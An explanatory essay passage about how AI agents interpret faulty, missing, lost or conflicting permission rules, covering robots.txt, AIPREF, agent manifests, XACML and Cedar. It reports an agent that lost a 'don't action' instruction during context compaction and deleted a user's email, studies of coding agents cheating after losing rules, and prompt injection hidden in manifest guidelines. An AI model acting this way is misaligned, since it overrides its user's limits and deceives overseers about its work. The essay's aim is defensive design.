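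A fault in one preference can invalidate others. In "train-ai=n, Search=n", the capital S makes the whole statement unreadable, so the correctly written refusal of training is lost too. Repeating a category is also risky because only its last value counts. A publisher who writes "train-ai=n" and later adds a bare "train-ai" to the same statement ends up with an unknown preference for training.

A cautious default would protect publishers in all these cases, unless they had also made another statement elsewhere. When an application finds several statements, the draft's usual procedure lets a refusal override a permission, but an unknown preference overrides nothing. Suppose a page's header contains train-ai="n" while an old line in robots.txt contains train-ai=y. The header's refusal would override the permission if it were written without quotation marks. Because the quotation marks make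 the header's preference unknown, training is allowed whatever default the application uses.

### Fields that older agents don't know

A correct field from a newer version of a format can look like a mistake to older software. Marro and colleagues want agent-permissions.json to grow without breaking existing agents, so they describe new verbs and conditions as optional extensions that an agent may ignore if it doesn't recognize them. As with the spending limit described earlier, an older agent that ignores a new condition may see a wider permission than the owner gave. They mention a richer form of human approval as one possible addition. If the ink shop put such a condition on its "buy" button, an older agent that ignored it would conclude that it could buy without approval.

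The format's official specification, by the Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group, is stricter than the paper. Its schema permits no extra fields, so the new condition would make the whole file invalid for an older agent, which would then ignore the shop's prohibitions as well. The specification has a more precise rule for unknown verbs, which agents must treat as disallowed. But the schema lists every valid verb, so a file with a new verb fails the check before an older agent can apply that rule.

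AIPREF has a similar weakness. Its syntax lets a preference carry extra parameters, and the current draft requires software to ignore unrecognized ones. If a future version used a parameter to attach a condition to "ai-use=y", older software would treat the preference as an unconditional permission.

The X.509 standard for digital certificates, which browsers use to confirm that they have reached the right website, lets whoever issues a certificate mark an extension as critical. Software may skip an unknown extension that isn't marked critical, but it must reject the certificate if it can't process one that is. One critical extension limits a certificate authority to particular domains, such as those of a single company. Software that skipped it could accept the authority's certificates for any website.

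The writer of a field knows whether it narrows a permission, and the flag lets the writer decide whether others may ignore it. A manifest could use a milder version, in which an unknown critical condition blocks only the action it applies to. Older agents would then be barred from using the shop's "buy" button, but the rest of the file would still apply. The flag has to exist from the format's first version, because agents built before it would ignore both the flag and the field. Owners would also have to use it sparingly, since each critical field shuts out agents that nobody has updated.

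Smaller formats for agents handle unknown fields differently. Under JSON Agents, software should ignore fields that carry an extension marker and treat any other unknown field as a violation. *AEM Manifest Schema*, a format for the permissions of agent add-ons, accepts no unknown fields at any level. The draft standard from limecloud advises software to ignore unknown fields, although its formats include approval requests and permission grants. This is convenient for developers but risky, because if a later version adds a limit to a grant, older software would ignore the limit.

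### Language models as readers

A language model can read a file without relying on a formal grammar. It can usually work out what "Disalow" means, or what an owner intended by typing "only with permission" in a field that should contain true or false. It may even make sense of a JSON file with a missing comma, which standard parsers reject entirely.

Nobody can list in advance which malformed signals a model will accept. Models usually generate text partly at random, and how they interpret a text also depends on the rest of the prompt. The same manifest could therefore lead to different decisions on different visits. How often this happens with permission files is unclear.

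*CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) applies the language-theoretic argument to messages between agents. O'Connor argues that it is undecidable whether an arbitrary natural-language message will cause harm, and proposes a restricted language instead. It has eight basic message types, and agents can extend it only in ways that leave each message with a single parse. A proof-checking program verified that the parser accepts exactly the messages the grammar allows. Undecidability means that no check can be right about every possible message, but it reveals little about how often models misread ordinary ones. O'Connor also acknowledges that the language can't formally constrain meaning, so a message that parses correctly may still ask for something harmful.

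Models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model reads. A manifest's plain-language guidelines are one place to hide them. Marro and colleagues argue that the manifest is only one more source of untrusted text, which agents already read. They recommend keeping its rules separate from the user's task, applying safety filters, and limiting which parts of it can influence critical actions.

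Still, a manifest differs from other page text because the agent consults it to find out what it may do. A sentence telling agents that they may pay without confirmation would look odd on an ordinary product page but normal in a manifest.

Developers can limit the damage by letting the model interpret the manifest but having ordinary code accept only interpretations that restrict the agent. A hostile shop could then use its guidelines to make the agent do less on the shop's own site, which it could also do by blocking the agent, but it couldn't remove a spending limit the user had set.

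This arrangement needs a further rule for guidelines that require an action. The working group's sample file includes a harmless instruction for agents to add "_bot" to their username when they register an account. Another site could require agents to enter the user's phone number. An agent may treat such a requirement as a reason to stop, but it shouldn't comply merely because the requirement is in the manifest.

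### Generous with prohibitions, narrow with grants

Google's treatment of misspellings suggests a general rule that agents should recognise faulty prohibitions generously and faulty grants narrowly. An agent that misses a prohibition may do something the owner plainly didn't want, such as making a payment or deleting a record, which can be hard to reverse. If it misses a grant, the task usually stops or waits for a person.

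The rule is harder to apply when a fault could affect both prohibitions and grants, as with the misspelt "User-agnt" line. An agent can avoid classifying the fault by reading the file once with the faulty part removed and once with it repaired, then acting only if both versions allow the action. Here, the prohibitions below the line disappear when it is removed but apply when it is repaired, so the agent obeys them.

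To test the rule, suppose the ink shop publishes a manifest with "strict" set to false, which allows any action that no rule covers. The owner makes three mistakes:

- The "buy" button requires a person's confirmation, but the owner misspells the name of the confirmation field.
- A rule forbids changes to the saved delivery address, but the owner puts the word "false" in quotation marks, which makes it text instead of a true-or-false value.
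- A correct rule forbids all downloads, and another makes an exception for the invoice, but the owner puts the word "true" in quotation marks.

The agent's operator permits all three actions unless the site objects. The table shows what the agent would do under four reading policies.

| Action | Reject the whole file | Skip the faulty parts | Repair every fault | Asymmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
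| Buy the ink | Buys without asking | Buys without asking | Asks first | Asks first |
| Change the address | Changes it | Changes it | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Download the invoice | Downloads it | Does not download it | Downloads it | Does not download it |

Rejecting the whole file is the strictest policy, but here it lets the agent do everything. It would stop all three actions if the operator instead blocked anything a site hadn't expressly permitted. Skipping only the faulty parts keeps the ban on downloads but loses the other two restrictions.

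Repairing every fault gives the owner exactly what they wanted, and the asymmetric rule does slightly worse because the user doesn't get the invoice. The case for the asymmetric rule therefore depends on other files, where the agent guesses wrongly about a grant or someone has written faulty text hoping for a generous guess. Missing an invoice is a small loss compared with the benefit of that protection. A shop that misspells the permission for its checkout is hurt more, because it loses every order from agents that follow the rule.

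An agent that doesn't validate the file could do worse than any of these policies. In Python and JavaScript, any non-empty text counts as true when a program tests it, so code that simply tests the "allowed" field would treat "false" in quotation marks as permission to change the address.

Every policy except outright rejection also requires a file that software can break into parts. Robots.txt works because a program can read it line by line. If the shop's manifest were missing a comma, a standard JSON parser would return nothing, and the agent would have to discard the file or rely on a language model to repair it.

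Agents also need limits on how generously they read prohibitions, because an agent that treated any odd text as a possible prohibition could rarely act. Developers would do better to agree on a published list of repairs. That would also meet the demand to be definite, but it wouldn't answer Thomson and Schinazi's objection that tolerated faults persist.

Obeying a doubtful prohibition is not always the cautious choice either. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a monthly ink subscription, and a garbled rule seems to bar agents from using the "cancel" button. An agent that obeys the rule without telling the user leaves them paying for ink they no longer want.

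## Missing signals and what silence means

A garbled rule shows that the site owner wanted to control visits in some way, but an agent that receives no rule has less evidence of what the owner wants. The ink shop may never have written a rule about purchases, the agent may be unable to fetch the rule because a server is down, or the agent may have read it earlier and lost it. The shop may not object to purchases in the first case, but in the other two it has already stated a wish that the agent doesn't have.

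Software can often distinguish a missing file from an unreachable one, because a working server normally returns "404 Not Found" when a file doesn't exist. A lost rule is harder to detect, since the agent usually gets no sign that anything is missing.

### Unreachable policy files

The robots.txt standard treats absent and unreachable files in opposite ways. Every reply from a web server carries a three-digit status code. Codes from 400 to 499 indicate a problem with the request, such as an address that doesn't exist, and codes from 500 to 599 indicate a fault in the server. Koster and colleagues set these rules for a crawler that requests the file:

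| Result of the request | What the crawler does |
|---|---|
| The file arrives | Must follow the rules it can parse |
| A code from 400 to 499 | May access anything on the site |
| More than five redirects in a row | May treat the file as unavailable, and so access anything |
| A code from 500 to 599, or a network failure | Must assume that the whole site is off limits |
| The failure lasts a long time, such as 30 days | May treat the file as unavailable, or keep using a saved copy |

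Koster and colleagues give no reasons for the split, but there are plausible ones. A 404 comes from a working server, and sites without a robots.txt file have always been open to crawlers. A server fault doesn't show whether the file exists, and further visits could add to the load on a struggling server. The time limit keeps one broken file from shutting a site out of search engines forever.

The range from 400 to 499 covers more than missing files, however. It includes 403, which a server sends to refuse a visitor, and 429, which it sends when a visitor should slow down. Under the standard, a crawler that receives either code when it requests robots.txt may access anything on the site that the server doesn't also block. Some programs don't follow this rule. Python's parser treats a 403 as a ban on crawling the site, and Google's crawler treats a 429 as a server fault.

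Both halves of the rule can also be abused. Someone who can delete the file, or trap crawlers in a loop of redirects, removes every prohibition in it. Someone who can make the server return errors for that one address shuts out all compliant crawlers, even if the rest of the site works. An agent that applied these rules to the ink errand would abandon the order in the second case, even though the shop was open and willing to sell.

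### Soft-fail checks in browsers

Web browsers have long used a check that fails open. If the secret key behind a website's digital certificate is stolen, the authority that issued the certificate can revoke it, but browsers still have to detect the revocation. For years they checked with the authority while connecting, often through a service called OCSP. *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post on Chrome engineer Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, describes two ways to handle a check that gets no response. The browser can reject the certificate, which is called hard-fail, or accept it, which is called soft-fail.

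Browsers chose soft-fail for practical reasons. Connections to the checking services sometimes failed at random. Hotel Wi-Fi networks often require guests to log in on a page that needs a certificate, while blocking the service that could check it. If every browser had required an answer, an attacker could have made many websites unreachable by overloading one authority's service.

But soft-fail gave almost no protection against the attacks that mattered. To exploit a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi access point. That attacker can usually block the browser's revocation check too, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", which is worthless even if it works 99% of the time.

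Langley made an exception for signed programs and documents, because someone who emails a victim a malicious program may not control the victim's network and so may be unable to block the check. Failing open is therefore less dangerous when the person who would gain from a missing signal can't suppress it. Suppose the ink agent asks its operator's server before each payment whether the shop is on a list of known frauds, and pays if it gets no reply. The check still offers some protection from a fraudulent shop on the other side of the world, but none if the fraudster also controls the office Wi-Fi.

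Browser makers eventually came to rely less on live revocation checks. Chrome began sending its users a list of important revocations in advance. To hide a revocation from a browser, an attacker then had to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, instead of blocking one live check during the attack. But according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), recent versions of the list included only about 1% of roughly four million revocations.

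Firefox now keeps a compressed list of all revocations recorded in public certificate logs. It updates the list every 12 hours, downloading an average of 300 kB a day. With this list in place, Mozilla planned to stop live checks for the most common type of certificate in Firefox 142. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* gives hard-fail "to the greatest extent possible" as the aim. A local list makes this more practical because the browser rarely has to wait for an answer.

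Langley also suggested issuing certificates that last only days, so that the authority can withdraw one by not renewing it. Agent developers could use both methods. An operator could send its policies to agents in advance, and a user's permission to spend money could expire unless the user renews it.

### Instructions that an agent loses

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the agent's software usually replaces the earlier history with a summary, which developers call compaction. If the summary leaves out a restriction, the agent continues the task without that restriction.

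Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported such a case in February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction and began deleting her mail. She sent several messages telling it to stop, but finally had to run to the computer hosting it.

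The evidence for the cause is Yue's own explanation. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents the case as her report and links to a single news article. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find but might have missed one.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation with a similar task in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete but not act until told to. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), their software compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion. The agent never deleted mail before compaction in 100 sessions, but did so afterwards in 30 of them.

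The summary left out the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8%). This supports Yue's explanation, but the missing rule doesn't explain every deletion. When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule straight after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 sessions. In one session they describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

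Restrictions seem especially likely to disappear during compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) identified 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the restrictions. An agent can also recover many details from its saved files, but a user's "don't touch this" may exist only in the conversation.

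The loss grows over a long task because each summary builds on the last. In a separate test, Salle and colleagues gave coding agents three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, although the software included an instruction to keep constraints. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. These models date from early 2026 or before, and Salle and colleagues think newer ones may write better summaries. Cheating began before the first summary, so lost rules can't explain why it started.

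Wang and colleagues measured much heavier losses overall than Salle did. In their tests, summaries kept only 17% of the restrictions the researchers had inserted, while summaries in Salle's real sessions kept 81% of all requirements. The studies aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models and often joined unrelated conversations to make a long history. Salle's total also includes the requirements about what to build, which rarely disappear.

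A partial remedy is to store restrictions outside the summary. Wang and colleagues wrote a tool that extracts them from the conversation and attaches them to each new summary, which raised retention above 90%. The tool can still miss a restriction, and the agent can disobey one that was attached.

### The case for default deny

An agent that has forgotten a prohibition can't notice that it's missing, so the outcome depends on whether the agent's software lets it act without express permission. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that designers "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". They called this fail-safe defaults and credited E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965.

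They gave two main arguments. First, designers of a large system will overlook some objects, and it is safer if nobody can reach those. Second, a mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing someone who should have access, and that person soon notices, while a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to fail by letting people in, which may go unnoticed during normal use.

Yue's instruction was an exclusion of this kind, and it existed only in the agent's memory. If the software had instead refused every deletion without a recorded approval, it would have blocked the deletion even if compaction had made the agent forget that it needed approval. If a summary dropped a permission, the agent would only have to ask again.

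Recent designs for agents apply the same principle. *SkillGuard* (2026), a framework for controlling the add-on skills that agents load, denies any operation that nobody has explicitly authorised. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an action goes ahead only if every applicable layer of control approves it. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) borrows from earlier proposals for networks that are "off by default". For each transfer of data, an agent would need a permit specifying the destination, the type of data and the purpose. A trusted authority would issue the permits so that the agent couldn't write its own.

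Some commercial agents ask a person instead of refusing. Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that Claude and Codex asked the user by default. Asking means the task can still go ahead, although frequent questions have drawbacks.

Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They also counted "unauthorized denial of use", in which an intruder keeps a legitimate user out, as a security violation. Default deny makes this easier for anyone who can suppress a grant of permission. Their argument that mistaken denials are quickly detected is weaker on the open web. An employee who can't open a file complains to the administrator, but a shop's owner sees nothing when an agent stays away.

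### The case for default allow

Most websites have never published a policy for agents, and agent-permissions.json is too new for its absence to reveal much about an owner's wishes. An agent that required a manifest before opening a page could use very little of the web. People put pages on public servers so that others can visit them, and ordinary browsers request those pages without express permission.

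Blocking everything unfamiliar also harms people site owners don't want to exclude. Marro and colleagues argue that blanket blocking undermines useful automation, convenient shopping and accessibility tools. A blind customer might use an agent to read the ink shop's pages aloud and fill in the order form. If the agent treated the missing manifest as a refusal, it would deny the customer a service the shop offers everyone else, even though the shop might not know that manifests exist.

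This argument is strongest for reading public pages, where an unwanted visit usually does little harm and the owner can still block access. It is weaker when there are many agents, because a shop that leaves its price list open to human customers hasn't agreed to have thousands of agents load it every minute. The argument also does little to justify payments or deletions, since a shop's open website is no evidence of what the user wants to spend.

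### Weak and strong permission

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished two senses of permission in *Norm and Action* (1963). An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it. It is strongly permitted if the relevant authority has also considered the act and decided to permit it. If the ink shop's robots.txt has no rule about the checkout, a crawler has weak permission to visit it, and adding the line "Allow: /checkout" would make that permission strong.

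Default allow treats weak permission as enough to act on, while default deny requires strong permission. When files are missing or instructions have been lost, an agent that finds no prohibition may not have even weak permission. Yue, for example, had forbidden the deletions, and her prohibition still applied after the agent lost the instruction.

English law uses both standards, depending on who is acting. Private citizens may do anything the law doesn't forbid, but public bodies need legal authority for what they do. The judge John Laws set this out in 1994 in a case about Somerset County Council, which had banned deer hunting on land it owned. A private landowner could have banned hunting for almost any reason. The council held its land and powers for the public's benefit, so it had to justify the ban under the statute that gave it those powers.

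An agent resembles a citizen in some relationships and an official in others. When it visits the ink shop, it stands in for a customer, who needs no express permission to look at products or place an order. Weak permission from the shop therefore seems enough for ordinary browsing and buying. But when the agent uses the customer's card, it exercises someone else's power, much as the council did, so it needs authority from the user and can't rely on a lack of objection.

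A request can authorise steps it doesn't mention. A user who asks for printer ink evidently authorises the agent to pay a normal price for it, just as an employer who sends an assistant to buy stamps authorises paying for them. The request doesn't authorise a yearly subscription, even if neither the user nor the shop has forbidden one.

Comparing an agent to a customer has limits. A person can visit only a few shops in an hour and can usually tell when staff object. An agent may make thousands of visits, often as one of many copies run by a single company. Someone could reasonably argue that an agent with this kind of power should have to justify its actions to websites too, as an official would. This objection is stronger for mass data collection than for one purchase for one customer.

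### What current designs do

When a publisher states no preference under AIPREF, every category is "unknown", and each developer again chooses the default. Keller and Thomson may have left the default open partly because they intend the vocabulary both for countries where a stated preference creates legal obligations and for countries where it doesn't. A universal default could contradict the law in some countries.

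The value "unknown" preserves von Wright's distinction, since only "allowed" records that a publisher has given permission. But "unknown" covers both publishers who never considered AI training and publishers who typed a refusal that software can't read. A developer who wants to treat these publishers differently has to record the cause separately.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has pessimistic defaults for unlabelled tools. A toolmaker can add hints stating, for example, that a tool only reads data or that its changes are not destructive. Without these hints, a tool, such as one that makes payments, counts by default as one that can change data destructively, is unsafe to run twice with the same input and deals with outside parties.

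The protocol lets the agent's software decide what to do with such a tool, so this still isn't default deny. One program might ask the user before every use, and another might run the tool without asking. Under the specification, developers also shouldn't rely on hints from untrusted servers. Otherwise a dishonest toolmaker could avoid the pessimistic defaults by labelling a payment tool as read-only.

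AC4A, an access control system for agents, uses different defaults for different routes to the same service (Sharma and Grossman, 2026). It checks an agent's permissions before the agent can use a protected part of a web page or call an application's programming interface directly. For web pages, a configuration file lists the protected elements. An element that matches no entry needs no permission and stays visible to the agent. Sharma and Grossman consider this practical because a page can have thousands of elements, most of them items such as headings and logos.

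The application's developer has to decide what happens to a direct call that isn't on the list. Sharma and Grossman describe it as conservative to block unlisted calls unless the user has granted a broad permission. The table compares the possible designs.

| Design | What is missing | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AIPREF | A preference for a category of use | The value is "unknown" and each developer chooses a default |
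| MCP | Hints about a tool | The tool counts as potentially destructive, but the agent's software decides whether to run it |
| AC4A, web pages | An entry for a page element | The agent can see and use the element |
| AC4A, direct calls | An entry for a call | The application's developer decides, and the conservative choice is to block |

AC4A's default for web pages depends on someone keeping the list up to date. If an entry protects any button containing "Buy now" and the ink shop changes the wording to "Place order", the entry no longer matches and the agent can press the button without permission. Separate protection for the user's card might still stop the payment. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that errors in the lists can allow unauthorised access, and they consider maintaining the lists the system's most significant practical limitation.

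Default allow can also get into code by accident. Sharma and Grossman's sample code for a calendar decides what kind of permission a call needs by looking for words in its name. Names containing "create" or "add" need permission to create events, while names with none of the listed words need only permission to read. "Delete" isn't on the list, so an agent with read access could call "delete_event", even though Sharma and Grossman elsewhere class deletion as a form of writing. The system as a whole denies access by default, but this line of code requires only read permission for any call its author didn't anticipate.

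### How courts treat silence

Courts have had to decide what a website owner's silence means, mainly in disputes over copying. In *Field v. Google* (2006), Blake Field, a lawyer who had published his writing online, sued Google for copyright infringement in a Nevada federal court because it stored copies of his web pages and offered them to searchers. He knew that Google would store his pages and that a simple tag in their code would prevent it, but he chose not to use the tag. The court held that this gave Google an implied licence, and it also accepted several other defences.

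The ruling depended on Field knowing about both the use and the accepted way to refuse it, which made his silence evidence of consent. The ink shop's owner may never have heard of agent-permissions.json, so a missing manifest is much weaker evidence. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a federal court in New York rejected a broader version of the argument. Meltwater, a news-monitoring company, claimed an implied licence partly because the websites it copied from had not used robots.txt to exclude it. The judge declined to make copyright owners responsible for preventing unauthorised copying.

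European law gives silence a more definite meaning. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone may copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. For online works, the reservation must be in a suitable form, such as a machine-readable one. Copying is therefore allowed if the owner says nothing or objects in a form that doesn't count.

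Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, tested this rule by suing LAION, a non-profit that had compiled a huge dataset of image links and descriptions. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency whose terms of use, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloading. In September 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under a separate exception for scientific research. But it suggested, without having to decide the point, that a refusal in ordinary language might be machine-readable, since AI systems can understand it.

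The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 and took a narrower view of the refusal. It held that LAION could also rely on the general exception for text and data mining, because Kneschke had not shown that technology available in 2021, when LAION made the copy, could process the agency's wording as a refusal. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

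If machine-readability depends on the technology of the time, a refusal that had no legal effect in 2021 might have one today. Language models can now read a shop's terms of use and recognise a ban on automated purchases. The German rulings concern copying, so they don't settle whether an agent may place an order. But a developer whose agent reads a site's product descriptions in plain English would struggle to argue that it couldn't recognise a refusal written the same way on that site.

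## Conflicting rules and how systems combine them

An agent that reads a shop's terms of use as well as its policy files finds more rules, and some of them will conflict. The agent then needs a combining rule, a fixed procedure that turns several allow and deny results into one decision. Companies had this problem long before AI agents, because their legal, finance and IT departments all write rules about the same systems. Security engineers built access-control languages to combine such rules, and these languages also specify what happens when a rule doesn't work.

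### Why allow and deny are not enough

Suppose the operator of the ink agent has written one rule that permits payments to approved shops and another that forbids payments with a card reported stolen. If the shop isn't on the approved list, the first rule doesn't apply, so it neither permits nor forbids the payment. If the server that holds the list of stolen cards is down, nobody can tell whether the second rule applies. A program that could record only "allow" or "deny" for each rule would have to guess in both cases.

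XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, avoids the guess by using four results:

- **Permit**: a permission applies.
- **Deny**: a prohibition applies.
- **NotApplicable**: no rule covers the request.
- **Indeterminate**: an error or missing information prevents an answer.

The standards body OASIS maintains the language. The approved standard is *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), but the description below follows OASIS's 2024 draft of version 4.0. A newer OASIS draft, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), extends the approach to formats other than XML and keeps the same four results.

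Each XACML rule has an effect, either Permit or Deny, and usually a condition. The rule returns its effect if the condition is true and NotApplicable if it is false. If the program can't evaluate the condition, the rule returns Indeterminate with a letter showing what it might have returned. A Deny rule then returns Indeterminate{D}, because it could have returned Deny but never Permit, and a Permit rule returns Indeterminate{P}. A group of rules can also return Indeterminate{DP}, which means that either answer was possible.

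The letters in results such as Indeterminate{P} fix a fault in earlier versions of XACML. *A Formal Language for Specifying Policy Combining Algorithms in Access Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2008) describes a request that one group of rules permits, while a second group contains a broken permission and a prohibition that doesn't apply. The broken rule could only have permitted the request or had no effect, but XACML denied the request because it treated any error in a group as a possible denial. Under the 4.0 draft, the second group returns Indeterminate{P} and the request is permitted.

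Li and colleagues treat an error as uncertainty over a set of possible results. If every possible result leads to the same decision, the error doesn't matter. This is also the principle behind the earlier suggestion to read a malformed file twice, once with the faulty part removed and once with it repaired.

### Four combining rules

Whoever writes an XACML policy chooses how to combine its rules. Under deny-overrides, a single Deny makes the result Deny. Without one, a Permit stands only if no rule that failed to evaluate could have produced a Deny. Permit-overrides works the same way, with Permit and Deny swapped.

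First-applicable, which firewalls typically use, checks the rules in their listed order, stops at the first one that returns Permit, Deny or an error, and gives that result. Deny-unless-permit returns Permit if any rule does and Deny in every other case, so it never leaves a request undecided.

The table applies all four to one permission and one prohibition, with the permission listed first. "Error" means the program could not evaluate the rule.

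| Permission | Prohibition | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable | Deny-unless-permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies | Applies | Deny | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Applies | Doesn't apply | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Applies | Error | Indeterminate{DP} | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Doesn't apply | Applies | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | Deny |
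| Doesn't apply | Error | Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate | Deny |
| Error | Applies | Deny | Indeterminate{DP} | Indeterminate | Deny |
| Error | Doesn't apply | Indeterminate{P} | Indeterminate{P} | Indeterminate | Deny |
| Error | Error | Indeterminate{DP} | Indeterminate{DP} | Indeterminate | Deny |

Deny-unless-permit can permit a request that a working rule forbids, as the top row shows, even though it sounds like the most cautious choice. It is cautious when rules are silent or fail, but not when they conflict. For caution in all three cases, an author can put the rules in a group that uses deny-overrides and place that group inside a policy that uses deny-unless-permit. The request then succeeds only if the inner group returns a clear Permit.

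Under first-applicable, the result can depend on the order of the rules. If the author listed the prohibition first, the top row would change to Deny and the third row to Indeterminate. Anyone adding a rule therefore has to know the other rules and where the new one belongs among them.

### The bias of the enforcing program

In XACML, one program works out the decision and another enforces it. The enforcing program receives only the word "Indeterminate", without the letter. Li and colleagues describe three types of enforcer. A deny-biased enforcer blocks the action unless it receives a Permit, and a permit-biased enforcer allows it unless it receives a Deny. The standard doesn't define what a base enforcer does when the result is Indeterminate or NotApplicable. The same rules can therefore lead to opposite outcomes in two applications.

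XACML's editors deliberately separated the combining rule from the bias. In the original version, deny-overrides turned an error in a group of rules into a Deny. A reader questioned this in 2009, and in a reply archived as OASIS's *XACML 3.0 wd 7*, one of the editors said the committee had recognised the problem and called it "bias". The editor thought the enforcing program or the policy's author should decide whether denial is the safe choice, rather than a general combining rule. The committee couldn't change the old rule without altering existing policies, so it added new rules under new names.

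Li and colleagues object that the enforcer receives too little information to choose well. It can't distinguish a broken permission from a broken prohibition, so it must treat both alike. The draft of 4.0 still removes the letter that shows which one broke before the result reaches the enforcer.

An enforcer can sometimes avoid relying on its bias. If a missing field caused the error, the response may name that field, and the enforcer may resend the request with the value filled in. A Permit can also come with obligations, tasks the enforcer must carry out, such as recording the access. The enforcer must block the action if it doesn't recognize an obligation or can't fulfil it, but it may ignore anything labelled as advice. This rule resembles the critical flag in digital certificates. An operator could express "a person must confirm" as an obligation, and software too old to recognize it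 would block the payment.

### Cedar and the skipped prohibition

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is simpler and returns only Allow or Deny. It allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* explains this choice with the example of a photo-sharing service. A user named Jane lets her friends view an album that contains a receipt tagged as private. The service has its own rule that nobody may open other people's private photos. Because a forbid policy overrides any permit, Jane's friends can't see the receipt she shared by mistake. The order of the policies doesn't matter, so the service can add a prohibition without working out where to put it.

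When a rule produces an error, Cedar skips it and decides as if the rule didn't exist. For a broken permit, this is cautious, since Cedar denies anything that no permit covers. For a broken forbid, it removes a protection. Suppose the ink agent's operator writes these two rules:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"pay", resource);

forbid(principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
unless { context.confirmed == true };
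```

The operator wants to allow payments only after a person has confirmed them. The agent's software sends a set of facts, called the "context", with each request. When a person confirms a payment, the software adds a "confirmed" field set to true. Otherwise, it leaves the field out instead of setting it to false.

The agent now tries to pay without confirmation. The permit applies, but the forbid refers to a missing field and causes an error, so Cedar skips it and allows the payment. The prohibition therefore fails whenever nobody has confirmed, which is the only case where it has something to prevent. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) shows the same fault in a rule meant to keep outsiders away from an administrator's connection.

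An XACML version of the rules, with deny-overrides and the field marked as required, gives a different result. The permission returns Permit and the broken prohibition returns Indeterminate{D}, which combine to Indeterminate{DP}. The enforcer receives "Indeterminate". A deny-biased enforcer blocks the payment, and a permit-biased one lets the agent pay.

However, XACML reports a missing field as an error only if the policy's author marked it as required. Otherwise, the program treats the field as an empty list. A rule that forbids payment unless the list contains "true" still blocks the payment, but a rule that forbids payment if the list contains "stolen" lets it through. OASIS warns of this danger with the example of a policy that grants access unless the person is a credit risk. If that fact is unknown, the person may get access, and some people may be able to withhold it.

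### Why Cedar skips errors, and what limits the damage

According to a comment in Cedar's source code, its developers debated other ways to handle errors and left room to add them, but skipping the policy that caused the error is still the only option. The comment doesn't explain why, though the choice fits a principle in Cedar's security guide that evaluating one policy can't affect the evaluation of another. If errors led to denial, a single faulty prohibition that covered every action could shut down a whole application, including parts that had worked for years. Skipping the rule keeps the application running but removes whatever protection the rule provided.

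AWS has also proved mathematically that any forbid that evaluates to true leads to a denial. The proof doesn't help the ink operator, because a forbid that ends in an error never evaluates to true.

Cedar's main safeguard is a check on the rules before they take effect. The developer writes a schema listing the fields a request may contain and their types, and a validator compares each rule with it. According to Cedar's validation documentation, the validator detects misspelt names, comparisons between text and numbers, and optional fields used without first checking that they exist. If the schema lists "confirmed" as optional, the validator rejects the ink operator's forbid. The operator can fix this by changing the condition to `context has confirmed && context.confirmed == true`. A missing field then makes the condition false instead of causing an error, so the prohibition applies.

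But the validator checks only the rules and doesn't look at requests. If the schema lists "confirmed" as required and the agent's software omits it, the rule passes validation but still fails when the agent tries to pay. Cedar has tools for checking requests against the schema, but using them is optional. Validation also can't rule out a few kinds of error, such as a sum too large for the computer to store or a reference to a record that doesn't exist.

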